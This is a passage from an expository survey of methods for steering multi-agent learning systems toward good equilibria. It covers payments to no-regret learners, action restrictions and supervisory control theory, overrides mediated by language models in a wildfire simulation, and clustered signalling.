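Many algorithms meet this condition. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives multiplicative weights as the most common one for games. The agent adds up what each action would have earned so far, multiplies each total by a step size $\eta$, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. With $m$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \ln m}$ when $\eta$ is chosen to suit $T$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 83, or 0.008 per round.

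These learners can have no regret and still end up at the worse equilibrium. If each hunter chooses stag with probability $q$, stag earns $4q$ on average and hare earns 3, so the hunters shift toward stag only when $q$ is above 3/4. Two hunters who start at 1/2 end up hunting hare. With the promise, stag earns $4q + 3.1(1-q)$ on average, which is above 3 for every $q$, so they end up hunting stag.

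This time the supervisor pays something, because for a while one hunter sometimes goes after the stag alone. With $\eta = 0.1$, the expected payments are about 21 per hunter over the whole run, however long it lasts. Each hunter eventually earns 1 more per round than it would from hare. Total payments are roughly inversely proportional to $\eta$, so slower learners cost more. The regret bound above uses a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. With that step size, total payments grow as $\sqrt{T}$, but the average payment per round still falls towards zero.

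### The steering problem and its payment rule

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask whether a supervisor can steer agents to a target equilibrium in any game, knowing the game but nothing about the agents' algorithms except an upper bound on their regret. In every round, the supervisor offers each agent a non-negative payment that depends on how everyone plays, and the agents' regret takes these payments into account. Steering succeeds if the supervisor's average payment and the distance between the actual outcomes and the target both tend to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. This distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between an outcome's actual frequency and its frequency under the target, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

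Start with games in which each agent makes a single move, all at the same time, and scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. The rule pays an agent nothing if it leaves its target action. If it takes the target action, it receives

- a small bonus $\alpha$, and
- a further 1 if any other agent has left the target.

The payment of 1 generalizes the promise to the lone stag hunter. It is at least as large as any payoff difference in the game, so an agent cannot lose by sticking to the target action when others deviate. Without the bonus, another action might earn exactly as much as the target action, and a no-regret learner could keep playing it forever. Together, the payment and the bonus make the target action earn at least $\alpha$ more than any other action, whatever the other agents do.

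Because of this lead, every round that an agent spends off target adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret. Its total regret is at most $R(T)$, so it spends at most a fraction $R(T)/(\alpha T)$ of the rounds off target. With regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, this is about $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$. The average payment is at most $\alpha$ plus the fraction of rounds in which another agent is off target. A larger bonus moves the agents to the target sooner but means higher payments once they are there. The two effects balance at $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$, where the average payment and the distance from the target both fall as $T^{-1/4}$, while no single payment exceeds a constant.

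Ignoring constants, both quantities fall to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.01 after 100 million, on a scale where the best possible payoff is 1. The total payment keeps growing, from 1,000 after 10,000 rounds to 1 million after 100 million.

The constants matter too. For two agents with regret $\sqrt{T}$, the theorem's bound is still 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.1 only after about 10 million. Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to tighten these figures. A commuter who chooses a route once a day would need 27 years to complete 10,000 rounds, so guarantees of this kind are mainly useful for software.

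The supervisor can leave out the bonus when the target action is better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, as stag is with the promise in place. The same argument then gives a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ divided by the margin, which after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 divided by the margin.

### Why a fixed total budget fails

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed sum is enough for a supervisor to steer all no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. Their proof uses two agents who can coordinate on A or on B, where B is better for both, and a supervisor with a total budget $B_0$ (in units of the highest payoff).

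After the first $B_0^2$ rounds, the learners in the proof coordinate on A whenever A is an equilibrium under the supervisor's current offers. When it isn't, they choose actions that make the supervisor pay more than 1/2. The supervisor can afford this at most $2B_0$ times, and after that the learners play A in every round. With a budget of $B_0 = 100$, they play A in all but at most 10,200 rounds.

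These are still no-regret learners, because the condition only requires average regret to vanish. Total regret may grow as $\sqrt{T}$, so an agent can eventually ignore any fixed sum. Ordinary algorithms are not designed to exhaust a budget this way, as the stag hunters with fixed $\eta$ show, but a supervisor that knows only a regret bound cannot rule it out.

### When the supervisor sees only the path of play

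Many interactions take several moves, with each agent acting on what it has seen. A strategy then specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might face, including those that never occur. If the supervisor can inspect whole strategies, for instance because owners submit their agents' code, steering works much as before. The supervisor pays each agent a bonus for following the target and compensates it so that its earnings vary with its own strategy as they would if every other agent followed the target. Payments of at most 3 suffice, and the rate is again $T^{-1/4}$.

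A supervisor usually sees only the moves agents make. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a larger stag hunt to show that, under this limit, no constant cap on payments works in every game. In each round, chance picks one of $n+1$ cases with equal probability. In $n$ of them, one hunter moves alone, earning 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag, and each case has a different hunter. In the remaining case, all $n$ hunters move in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each earns 1, but the first hunter to choose hare ends the hunt and leaves everyone with nothing. A hunter cannot tell which case it is in.

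Suppose all the hunters choose hare and the supervisor wants them to choose stag. It could pay a hunter for choosing stag when moving alone. That works, but hunters still move alone after everyone has switched, so the payments never fade. The only other possibility is to pay a hunter who opens the joint hunt with stag when the next one chooses hare. This never happens once all hunt stag, so the supervisor pays nothing in the long run, but it is also rare at the start. A given hunter opens the joint hunt with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, while choosing stag lowers its payoff by 1/2 with probability $1/(n+1)$. The payment must therefore exceed $n/2$. With 100 hunters that is more than 50 times the highest payoff in the game, and any fixed cap on the payment is too low once there are enough hunters.

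The remedy is to let the cap grow with the length of the run. If everyone follows the target along the observed path, each agent receives a small bonus. If somebody leaves it, every agent that has followed it receives a large payment $P$. The target action is no longer dominant, since an agent's reason to comply now depends on the others mostly complying. A large $P$ gets around this circularity because an agent that is off target when somebody else is too forfeits $P$, so joint deviations become rare. With $P$ growing as $T^{1/8}$, the distance from the target still falls as $T^{-1/4}$, but the average payment falls only as $T^{-1/8}$.

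So far the supervisor has known the target equilibrium from the start. Zhang, Farina and colleagues also describe a version, for when strategies are visible, that computes the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/6}$. The table lists each rate and its value at $T = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants.

| Setting | Largest single payment | Average payment | Distance from target |
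|---|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous move, or visible strategies | constant | $T^{-1/4}$ (0.10) | $T^{-1/4}$ (0.10) |
| Visible strategies, target computed during play | constant | $T^{-1/6}$ (0.22) | $T^{-1/6}$ (0.22) |
| Several moves, only the path visible | $T^{1/8}$ (3.2) | $T^{-1/8}$ (0.32) | $T^{-1/4}$ (0.10) |

With only the path visible, bringing the average payment down to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds.

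### Why some equilibria require advice

In all of these results, the target specifies exactly what each agent does. Other equilibria are mixed, which means that agents choose at random with particular probabilities. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 otherwise, while a third party suffers whenever they match. The best equilibrium for all three together has both agents flipping a fair coin. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that vanishing payments alone cannot steer learners there. An agent flips a coin only if it is indifferent between the actions, and the learners could instead settle on matching, which is also an equilibrium and leaves them no regret. To prevent that, the supervisor would have to offer large payments and would have to keep paying some of them.

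The supervisor can solve this problem with advice. It does the randomizing itself and privately recommends an action to each agent, which is free to ignore it. Because "follow the recommendation" is a single definite strategy, the supervisor can attach the same bonus and compensation to it as before, with the same rates up to constants.

A supervisor can also create new equilibria by coordinating its recommendations. In the two-machine example without advice, the only equilibrium that treats the agents alike has each choosing the fast machine with probability 0.8 and earning 3.6 on average. If the supervisor tosses a coin to decide which agent should take the fast machine and recommends the slow one to the other, each earns 5 on average. The agent sent to the slow machine earns 4 and would get only 3 by switching to the fast one, so it has no reason to disobey. Game theorists call this a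 correlated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already shown that a supervisor can secure any such equilibrium at no cost, by promising a large payment to an agent that obeys when another does not.

### How steering performed in experiments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the rule for observed paths on four small benchmark games: three-player Kuhn poker (a much simplified form of poker), a smuggling game with bribes, a miniature Battleship, and a game where two drivers compete for passengers. The agents learned with CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm for games with several moves. For each game, the researchers computed the best equilibrium in advance, let the agents play ten rounds without payments, and then started steering.

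In most cases a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring the agents exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds, which is better than the theory guarantees. Larger caps brought them there sooner but cost more. The theorem's settings were too extreme for practical use, so the experimenters kept the cap constant and adjusted the bonus to the agents' current distance from the target. But CFR+ is one well-behaved algorithm, and these results provide little evidence about learners as hard to steer as those in the budget proof.

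### Learning the agents' payoffs while steering

All of this assumes that the supervisor knows the agents' payoffs. A supervisor who doesn't can try to learn them by varying a payment and seeing when an agent changes its action, as Helou's principal does in the previous section, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain why this can fail with an arbitrary no-regret learner. Past payments remain in the agent's totals. If the agent has so far done better than every fixed action by $K$, and payoffs are between 0 and 1, it can do anything for the next $K$ rounds and still have no regret, so the supervisor can't infer its payoffs from its behaviour in those rounds.

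Their solution is for the supervisor to shift some payment in every round away from the actions the agent is using and towards the others. The agent pursues the highest total of payoff and payment, and the supervisor keeps removing the advantage of whatever it chooses. The average payments therefore come to offset the differences in the agent's own payoffs. If hare is worth 0.75 more than stag, for example, the average payment for stag ends up 0.75 higher, and the supervisor learns the difference from the payments. To study one agent among several, the supervisor pays the others to keep their actions fixed. Once it has learned the payoffs, it steers the agents, and its shortfall from the best attainable value falls as $T^{-1/4}$. This supervisor also counts payments against its own goal, so it may keep paying indefinitely for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, provided the outcome is worth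 the price. The method applies only to games with a single simultaneous move.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend the idea to games with several moves, where the supervisor sees only the path of play. To deal with the agents' memory, they use contexts, which are labels the supervisor shows before each round. They assume that an agent keeps a separate learning record for each label and has no regret within each one. An agent therefore starts with no history under a new label, and varying the payment works again.

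In their version of the stag hunt, a hunter facing a hare hunter earns 0.6 from hare and nothing from stag. To find this gap, the supervisor pays hunter 2 to stay with hare and offers hunter 1 a bonus for stag, first 0.25 for a long block of rounds and then 0.75 for another. If hunter 1 chooses stag in at least three quarters of a block, the gap is at most slightly more than the bonus. If it chooses stag in at most a quarter, the gap is at least slightly less than the bonus. A share in between is inconclusive, but the two bonuses are far enough apart that at least one block will give a bound. The supervisor then narrows the range of possible gaps by a tenth or more and repeats the test with new bonuses.

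The full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, spends about $T^{3/4}$ of the $T$ rounds on payment tests. In the other rounds, the supervisor gives recommendations and pays by the rule for observed paths. Throughout, the supervisor runs two learning procedures to improve the recommendations. One shifts them towards outcomes that the supervisor values. The other uses the latest estimates to find how the agents could gain most by disobeying, and penalises recommendations that would allow that gain. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the distance from the recommended play and the shortfall from the best equilibrium both fall as $T^{-1/4}$, while average payments fall as $T^{-1/8}$. These rates match those for a known target when only the path is visible, so not knowing the payoffs has almost no effect on them.

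The constants are less favorable. In the simpler procedure for simultaneous moves, the first block alone takes 9,216 rounds for two agents whose regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{N}$. A run of 10,000 rounds sets aside only 1,000 for testing, so it would end before the supervisor had learned anything about the payoffs. In games with several moves, a decision reached a tenth as often can take a hundred times as many rounds to test. The supervisor must also be able to pay up to $8nT^{1/8}$ at once, which for two agents and 10,000 rounds is 51 times the highest payoff.

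Yorulmaz and Başar ran the algorithm 20 times on the stag hunt and 10 times on two-player Kuhn poker, with CFR+ agents. In the stag hunt, the agents followed recommendations almost from the start, and most of the remaining delay came from the supervisor taking longer to find good ones. In poker, payments, distance and shortfall all fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds after an unsettled start. The plotted averages cover only the steering rounds and exclude what the supervisor paid during tests.

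*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) finds that when a supervisor commits to its payments and signals before observing the state of the world, successful steering requires constant payments rather than payments that fade.

### Are deployed agents no-regret learners?

Many learning agents, such as Q-learners that explore at a fixed rate, never stop making deliberate mistakes. In a stag hunt, a supervisor might promise to pay 3.10 to any player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. If two such Q-learners settle on stag but pick at random in 5% of rounds, each hunts hare in 2.5% of rounds, and the supervisor usually has to pay the other. The average payment then levels off at about 0.08 per player per round instead of falling to zero.

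Getting such agents to play stag takes longer than the payoff table suggests, because a Q-learner learns about a promised payment only by receiving it. Suppose both agents have settled on hare and estimate stag at 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. Stag overtakes hare only after 33 tries, which take about 1,300 rounds if an agent tries stag in 2.5% of them. A promise of 4 would cut this to 14 tries and 560 rounds, so with learners of this kind it is worth promising more than the minimum. If the agents have stopped exploring, no promise will change their behavior.

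The evidence for language models is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested them in repeated decisions and games with full feedback, and found that their average regret shrank over time for a large portion of the payoff sequences, but not all. The steering theorems require it to shrink for every sequence, including those the supervisor's payments create. Routing simulations by Goodyear and colleagues showed that the way a prompt presents past rounds also matters.

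Two newer papers suggest ways to give this a firmer basis. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models can infer the other agents' strategies from their play and respond to them, so their behaviour eventually approaches an equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game. That would help keep agents at a good equilibrium once they were there, but they could also settle on hunting hare, which is an equilibrium too. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes training models directly to have low regret. It shows that, for a model with a single attention layer, such training can lead to a known no-regret method. The result would still have to be extended to full-sized models, and the agents' owners would have to choose to train them this way.

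The agents' owners may want a different outcome from the supervisor. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies owners who let their no-regret agents pay one another, and examines in which games no owner would want to. In games where some owner does, those payments compete with the supervisor's. The target action may be better than the next best one only by the supervisor's bonus of $\alpha$, in which case a rival who offers slightly more than $\alpha$ can steer the same agents away.

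## Restricting or overriding actions

A barrier across the Braess shortcut cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65. The supervisor does not have to pay or charge drivers, or know how they value their time. A barrier also works sooner than a toll. After the toll of 22.5 minutes took effect, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 kept using the shortcut for three mornings, whereas a barrier diverts it on the first morning.

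### Why fewer options can help

A single agent gains nothing from losing an option, because it could have ignored it. When several agents lose an option, each is also affected by how the others change their behavior. If one driver gives up the shortcut while the rest keep using it, that driver's trip gets 5 minutes longer, but if all 4,000 give it up, each trip gets 15 minutes shorter.

An equilibrium survives any restriction that leaves its actions available, because agents that could not gain by switching away from it still cannot when they have fewer alternatives. Oesterle concludes that a supervisor can only get rid of a bad equilibrium by banning at least one action that agents use in it. The ban may create new equilibria, which can be better or worse.

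The benefit of closing roads also cannot exceed the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum, because closures cannot produce a traffic pattern that was impossible before. On networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, so closures can reduce total travel time by at most a quarter, and on the Braess network they reduce it by 19%.

Closing the shortcut leaves the average trip 0.31 minutes above the optimum, because the best pattern has 500 drivers on the shortcut and 3,500 off it. A rule that treats everyone alike can only open the shortcut to all of them or to none. Oesterle suggests granting access at random. Suppose a gate opens for each arriving car with probability 1/8, and a driver who is refused cannot try again that morning. Then 500 cars get through, give or take about 20, and the average trip takes almost the optimal 64.69 minutes. Each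 driver gets the fast trip about one morning in eight.

### Social laws and supervisory control

Computer scientists and engineers worked on restricting agents long before they had populations of learning agents. In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz looked for traffic laws that would prevent collisions between robots sharing a space but still let every robot reach its destinations. A designer chooses such a law before the system starts, and the robots then plan freely within it. Finding a law that meets both demands is computationally hard in general. Oesterle objects that a law fixed in advance must either restrict agents heavily or fail when they do something its designer did not foresee.

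Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems such as factory lines, which move from state to state through discrete events. Their supervisor watches the sequence of events and can disable some of them, called controllable events, such as a machine starting a job. It cannot disable uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown.

Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, $K$ the set that the designer permits, $\overline{K}$ the set of all beginnings of permitted sequences, and $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce exactly $K$ only if

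$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

No uncontrollable event may lead from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. When this condition fails, the supervisor has to step in earlier. Suppose a city wants to avoid having two broken-down cars on the shortcut at once. It can control the gate but not the breakdowns, so it has to keep the gate shut whenever a car is on the shortcut. Keeping the gate shut permanently would also satisfy the rule, but it would ban more than necessary.

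Ramadge and Wonham showed that there is always a single least restrictive supervisor, which permits everything that any successful supervisor could permit. It exists because the union of any two sets of sequences that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, so the supervisor can enforce the largest such set. Unlike the results of an equilibrium analysis, this guarantee holds whatever the agents want or learn. But it covers only goals of the form "this must never happen", which excludes goals such as a short average trip.

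### Oesterle's model of restricted agents

Oesterle's thesis brings restriction to agents that pursue their own rewards, and collects work published between 2021 and 2024. The model adds two things to a stochastic game: a utility function for the supervisor, which need not be social welfare, and a restriction function $\rho_i$ for each agent. In state $s$, agent $i$ must choose from the set $\rho_i(s) \subseteq A_i$, where $A_i$ contains all its actions. The agent learns which actions are available before it chooses. The degree of restriction is the share of actions that the supervisor bans,

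$$1 - \frac{|\rho_i(s)|}{|A_i|},$$

averaged over agents.

A supervisor that can restrict each agent separately could leave each one a single action and so dictate the outcome. To prevent this, Oesterle often requires the same restriction for all agents, or for all agents that observe the same thing. The thesis gives three methods for finding a good restriction in different kinds of system.

**Eliminating actions.** The 2021 method uses a record of how often each agent has taken each action in each state. The supervisor multiplies these frequencies to predict the agents' combined action, then calculates the expected cost of the next state. If that cost is above a threshold, the supervisor bans the action that contributes most to it, and repeats this until the cost is no longer above the threshold. Every agent can always choose to do nothing.

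Oesterle tested this on a simulated smart home where two, three or five programs could each switch one device per step, and the supervisor was meant to prevent the window from being open while the heating was on. For example, when the window is closed and the heating is off, one program might open the window half of the time and another might turn on the heating half of the time. The predicted risk is then 1/4, and banning either action removes it. Without a supervisor, the home spent about a quarter of the time in an unwanted state. The supervisor reduced this substantially, and needed fewer bans as its predictions improved.

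However, the programs followed fixed random policies, so none of them reacted to a ban. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of agents grows. With six actions each, five agents have 7,776 combined actions and ten have about 60 million.

**Learning which actions to allow.** In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, 2022), the supervisor is itself a reinforcement learner. Its action is to choose a set of allowed actions, its reward is the system's goal, and the agents are part of its environment.

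The test was a coordination game in which agents sat in a circle, and each played a card and saw only its own card and its two neighbours'. Each agent earned a reward when its card matched its neighbours' cards, while the supervisor earned one only when the whole circle matched. The smallest version had 5 agents and 3 cards, and the largest had 20 agents and 10 cards. Oesterle and colleagues ran each version ten times for 5 million steps.

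On the smallest version, agents without a supervisor learned to coordinate imperfectly. With 15 agents and 7 cards, unsupervised agents never learned to coordinate, but agents with a restricting supervisor often did. On the largest version, four of the ten supervised runs reached full coordination in more than 15–20% of steps, with the supervisor banning about half the cards.

A third arrangement, labelled "fully controlled", did about half as well as the restricting supervisor with 15 agents and failed completely with 20. Its supervisor had the same powers and banned about as many cards, but its agents, like the supervisor, earned a reward only when the whole circle matched. With 20 agents playing at random, that happens about once in $10^{19}$ rounds. The experiment therefore demonstrates the value of giving agents useful local feedback. It provides little evidence about how much a supervisor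 should restrict them, although Oesterle and colleagues read it as showing that leaving agents some freedom works better than dictating to them.

Oesterle and colleagues also tried to make the supervisor more lenient by subtracting a penalty for each ban from its reward. The supervisor then dropped nearly all its restrictions early in training and often never found any that worked, even in small games.

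**Searching over intervals.** When an action is a quantity, such as how much to produce, there are infinitely many possible restrictions. The 2023 method by Oesterle and Guni Sharon considers bans on one or more intervals. It finds the worst equilibrium of the current game and, for each action used there, creates a candidate restriction that bans a small interval around that action. It repeats this for every candidate until nothing is left to ban, then keeps the best restriction found. The search can skip restrictions that leave the worst equilibrium intact, because they cannot help.

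The method finds an optimal restriction if the intervals are small enough and every restricted game has an equilibrium. However, it has to calculate those equilibria, which requires the agents' reward functions. The claim that restriction requires no knowledge of preferences is true of a barrier that happens to be in the right place, but not of this method for finding that place.

### Two firms and a fragile ban

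Oesterle tested the search on the Cournot game, a standard model of competition between producers. Two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $120 - q_1 - q_2$, and each unit costs 12 to make. A firm's best reply to its rival's quantity $q$ is $54 - q/2$, so at equilibrium each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. If a supervisor caps each firm's production at 27, each produces 27 and earns 1,458, or 12.5% more.

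The search finds a different restriction with the same result. It bans quantities between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108, whereas the cap bans three quarters. When one firm produces 27, the other would earn the most by producing 40.5, the middle of the banned range. Its profit falls equally on both sides, so 27 is as good as 54, and extending the ban slightly beyond 54 makes 27 the better choice.

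This solution is fragile. If the gap ended at 53, a firm whose rival produces 27 would switch to producing 53, and together they would earn 2,240, less than the 2,592 they earn with no restriction. Capping production at 28 instead of 27 would hardly matter. A supervisor that minimises the share of banned actions would therefore choose the gap, which is the riskier rule.

Across markets of different sizes, the search raised profits by about 12.5% by banning about a quarter of the quantities, as theory predicts. The number of equilibrium calculations grew with the square of the range, although the theoretical worst case is exponential. However, social welfare here includes only the firms, not their customers. The supervisor in effect organises a cartel, raising the price customers pay from 48 to 66 per unit.

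How much the supervisor must restrict agents varies widely between games. In a version of the Braess network where two agents decide what share of their traffic to send over the shortcut, the search improved the outcome for a range of road conditions. In the most demanding case, the supervisor had to ban almost every share except zero to raise the combined payoff from 32 to 34.

### Road closures compared with tolls

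A supervisor can also find the Braess closure by trial and error. In a 2024 experiment, Oesterle gave a standard reinforcement learner control over the five roads of a small Braess network. The learner observed current travel times and chose which roads to open, while simulated drivers took the fastest available route. In 500,000 steps, it learned to close the shortcut, and average travel time fell from about 17 to about 15.

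Larger networks are harder. Oesterle cites a proof by the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly good choice of roads to close on every network. The best choice can also change with demand. Oesterle combined two Braess networks so that two groups of drivers shared some roads:

| Roads closed | Trip time, first group | Trip time, second group |
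|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| The first group's shortcut | 15 | 26 |
| That shortcut and a second road | 18 | 24 |

A supervisor that minimises total travel time should close one road when the first group is much larger than the second, and two roads when the second group is much larger.

The main evidence that restrictions are fair is the comparison with tolls, also from 2024. On the random network from the section on rewards, tolls and a closure saved about the same amount of time. The tolls rose on roads where congestion was currently slowing traffic. Simulated drivers differed in how much they cared about money, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each extra point lengthened a driver's trip by 0.74 steps under tolls but had no effect under the closure. Under tolls, this made a difference of nearly 4 steps between the extremes, on trips that averaged about 17. On a family of enlarged Braess networks,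 closures saved a few percentage points more time than tolls.

The experiments favoured closures. Oesterle picked the random network because closing one road there was known to help, and on the Braess family the supervisor knew the best closures from the start, while the tolls had to adjust to traffic. The fairness result was also almost guaranteed, since a closure involves no money and so has no direct reason to affect drivers differently according to how they value money. Closures may be unfair in ways the experiment did not measure, for example to people who live beside the closed road. A closure also stops a driver with an emergency, who could have used the road by paying a toll.

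### Restricting a learner without spoiling what it learns

Sometimes a supervisor wants to keep an agent from taking risky actions while it learns, without changing the behaviour it eventually learns. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, uses supervisory control theory to study when this is possible. One example is a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that may break down if the robot turns right twice in a row.

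Q-learning is only guaranteed to find the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A fixed ban on an action in some state prevents this, so the agent may never find the best policy if that policy uses the banned action. Chen's supervisor instead bases its bans on how the agent reached the state, so it may forbid an action on one visit and allow it on the next.

An agent on a four-by-four grid might be forbidden to move right twice in a row. It can still try every action in every square, because it can move right from a square if it entered that square from below. If the agent may instead move right only immediately after moving up twice, it can never move right in the bottom two rows, so it never learns the value of doing so there.

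The first rule does no lasting harm because of how Q-learning works in an environment with several states. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The maximum covers all the actions in $s'$, including any the supervisor forbids on this visit. The agent can therefore learn that two moves to the right are best without ever making them in succession. For the same reason, the policy it learns may break the rule as soon as the supervisor leaves.

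Chen proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a rule to preserve the optimum, which depends on whether the permitted sequences still let the agent try every action in every state. Enforcing a rule requires no knowledge of the environment, but checking the condition does. The result covers only known, deterministic environments and a single learner, since Q-learning loses its guarantee when several agents learn at once.

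On the Braess network, the supervisor would prefer the agents to forget what they learned. While the road is closed, a Q-learner's estimate for the shortcut stays at −80, and its estimates for the old routes rise to about −65. If the road reopens and one driver tries it while the others stay away, the trip takes only 40 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the shortcut has the highest estimate again after five such trips, so a temporary closure does not reduce travel times permanently.

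### Overriding what agents choose

A restriction leaves the agent to choose among the remaining actions, while an override replaces the agent's choice with the supervisor's. In a milder version between the two, the supervisor steps in only when an agent chooses a forbidden action, and substitutes the nearest permitted one. In another of Oesterle's 2024 experiments, a simulated vehicle had to cross a field with seven obstacles that it could not sense. When the supervisor corrected unsafe headings to the closest safe ones, the vehicle reached its goal far more often than without help, though usually not by a short route.

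In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) used language models to override learning agents even when the agents' actions were permissible. Three simulated aeroplanes learned to fight a wildfire by collecting water and dropping it on trees. The aeroplanes shared one policy, so the experiment tested overrides on a team, not on agents with conflicting interests.

Two kinds of controller issued instructions. A rule-based controller inserted the positions of planes and fires into a template and directed the planes to the closest fire. A natural-language controller used a language model, standing in for a human operator, to devise a strategy. In both cases a separate language model, the mediator, turned the instructions into target locations. The system then steered each plane to its target, overwriting the actions the plane's policy had chosen.

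Each intervention started a cooldown of 300 steps, during which the controller could not issue another. A plane that reached its target early flew by its own policy until the cooldown ended. Siedler and Gemp report in one place that this free flight lasted about 10 steps and in another that it lasted about 100, so the planes were under external control for between two thirds and nearly all of the time.

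Training lasted 300,000 steps, with ten trials per arrangement and two small language models from 2024 as mediators:

| Controller | Mediator | Average reward per episode | Reward for extinguishing trees | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Rule-based | Pharia-1 (7B) | 438 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Rule-based | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 376 | 15.8 | 3.1 |
| Natural-language | Pharia-1 (7B) | 372 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
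| Natural-language | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 331 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All the overrides helped. In Siedler and Gemp's results, the rule-based controller earned more than the natural-language controller on both measures and took less time, with either mediator. This contradicts their abstract, where they credit the natural-language controller with the stronger effect. The rule-based controller also kept its advantage over no controller in tests with four, five and six planes.

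It is less clear how much the planes learned, because the overrides were active during the training runs that produced the rewards, which therefore reflect the mediator's flying as well as the policy's. The planes learned by proximal policy optimization, which adjusts a policy using actions that the policy itself has recently chosen. Siedler and Gemp also trained it on the mediator's actions, which the policy might hardly ever have chosen. Unlike Q-learning, proximal policy optimization is not guaranteed to learn from actions selected by something other than the policy.

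### Where restriction fails

A ban requires power over the agents' actions. This is easy to arrange on a digital platform, where agents act by sending messages and the platform can refuse to process some of them. Oesterle concedes that it is much harder in physical systems, where the supervisor must be ready to stop an agent by force. The model assumes that agents comply. If a road is closed by a sign without a barrier, drivers can ignore it, and those who do reach End in 40 minutes while everyone else takes 65.

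A ban can also remove good options along with bad ones. The barrier that helps 4,000 commuters delays 2,000 holiday drivers by 15 minutes each. Oesterle gives a more abstract example, in which two agents each choose $a$, $b$ or $c$. The game looks the same to both, so one table gives the payoff of either agent:

| An agent's choice | Other chooses $a$ | Other chooses $b$ | Other chooses $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
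| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| $c$ | 0 | 6 | 4 |

In this game with nine outcomes, both agents choosing $c$ is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 8. The highest total is 9, when one agent chooses $b$ and the other $c$. Banning $c$ for both makes that outcome impossible and leaves them with a total of at most 4. Oesterle mistakenly concludes that no restriction improves the worst equilibrium of this game. Both agents choosing $a$ is also an equilibrium, with a total of only 2, and banning $a$ eliminates it.

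Finally, agents that lose a harmful action may turn to another one. Drivers who lose the Braess shortcut have only the two old routes, which are harmless when traffic splits evenly, but the Cournot firm that jumps across the gap to 53 does more damage than it did at 36. This is a particular problem for the elimination method, which assumes that a ban leaves the relative frequencies of the other actions unchanged. Under that assumption, an agent that used the banned action half of the time and two others a quarter of the time each would use those two equally after the ban. But an agent that learns will move towards whichever gives it the higher payoff, so the supervisor still needs to know something about the agent's preferences to predict which action that is.

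## Changing information, communication links and selected agents

A ban or toll works only if the supervisor can enforce it. A supervisor without that power may still control what agents hear, whom they can reach, or how a few agents of its own behave. Any of these can change the behaviour of agents that the supervisor never pays or restricts.

### One signal for each cluster of agents

A navigation app might show one message to commuters and another to delivery drivers. Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2023), in *Clustered Control of Transition-Independent MDPs*, study a planner that divides agents into clusters and sends one signal to each cluster. The planner has no model of what the agents want. For each agent $n$ it needs only the probability

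$$p(x_n' \mid x, \alpha_{c(n)})$$

that the agent does $x_n'$ next, given what all the agents are doing now ($x$) and the signal to the agent's cluster ($\alpha_{c(n)}$). It can estimate these probabilities from records of past behaviour, and then look for the signals that lead to the states it values most in the long run.

This approach needs a lot of data. Seven agents with two actions each can be in 128 joint states, so with three possible signals the planner needs 384 estimates per agent. With 20 agents it needs more than three million.

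The number of possible signal combinations also grows quickly with the number of clusters. Three signals and seven clusters give 2,187 combinations in every state. Fiscko and colleagues therefore improve the signal for one cluster at a time while holding the others fixed, which was about 620 times faster in a simulation with seven clusters. This method can get stuck at a combination that no single change improves, but an occasional full search corrects this.

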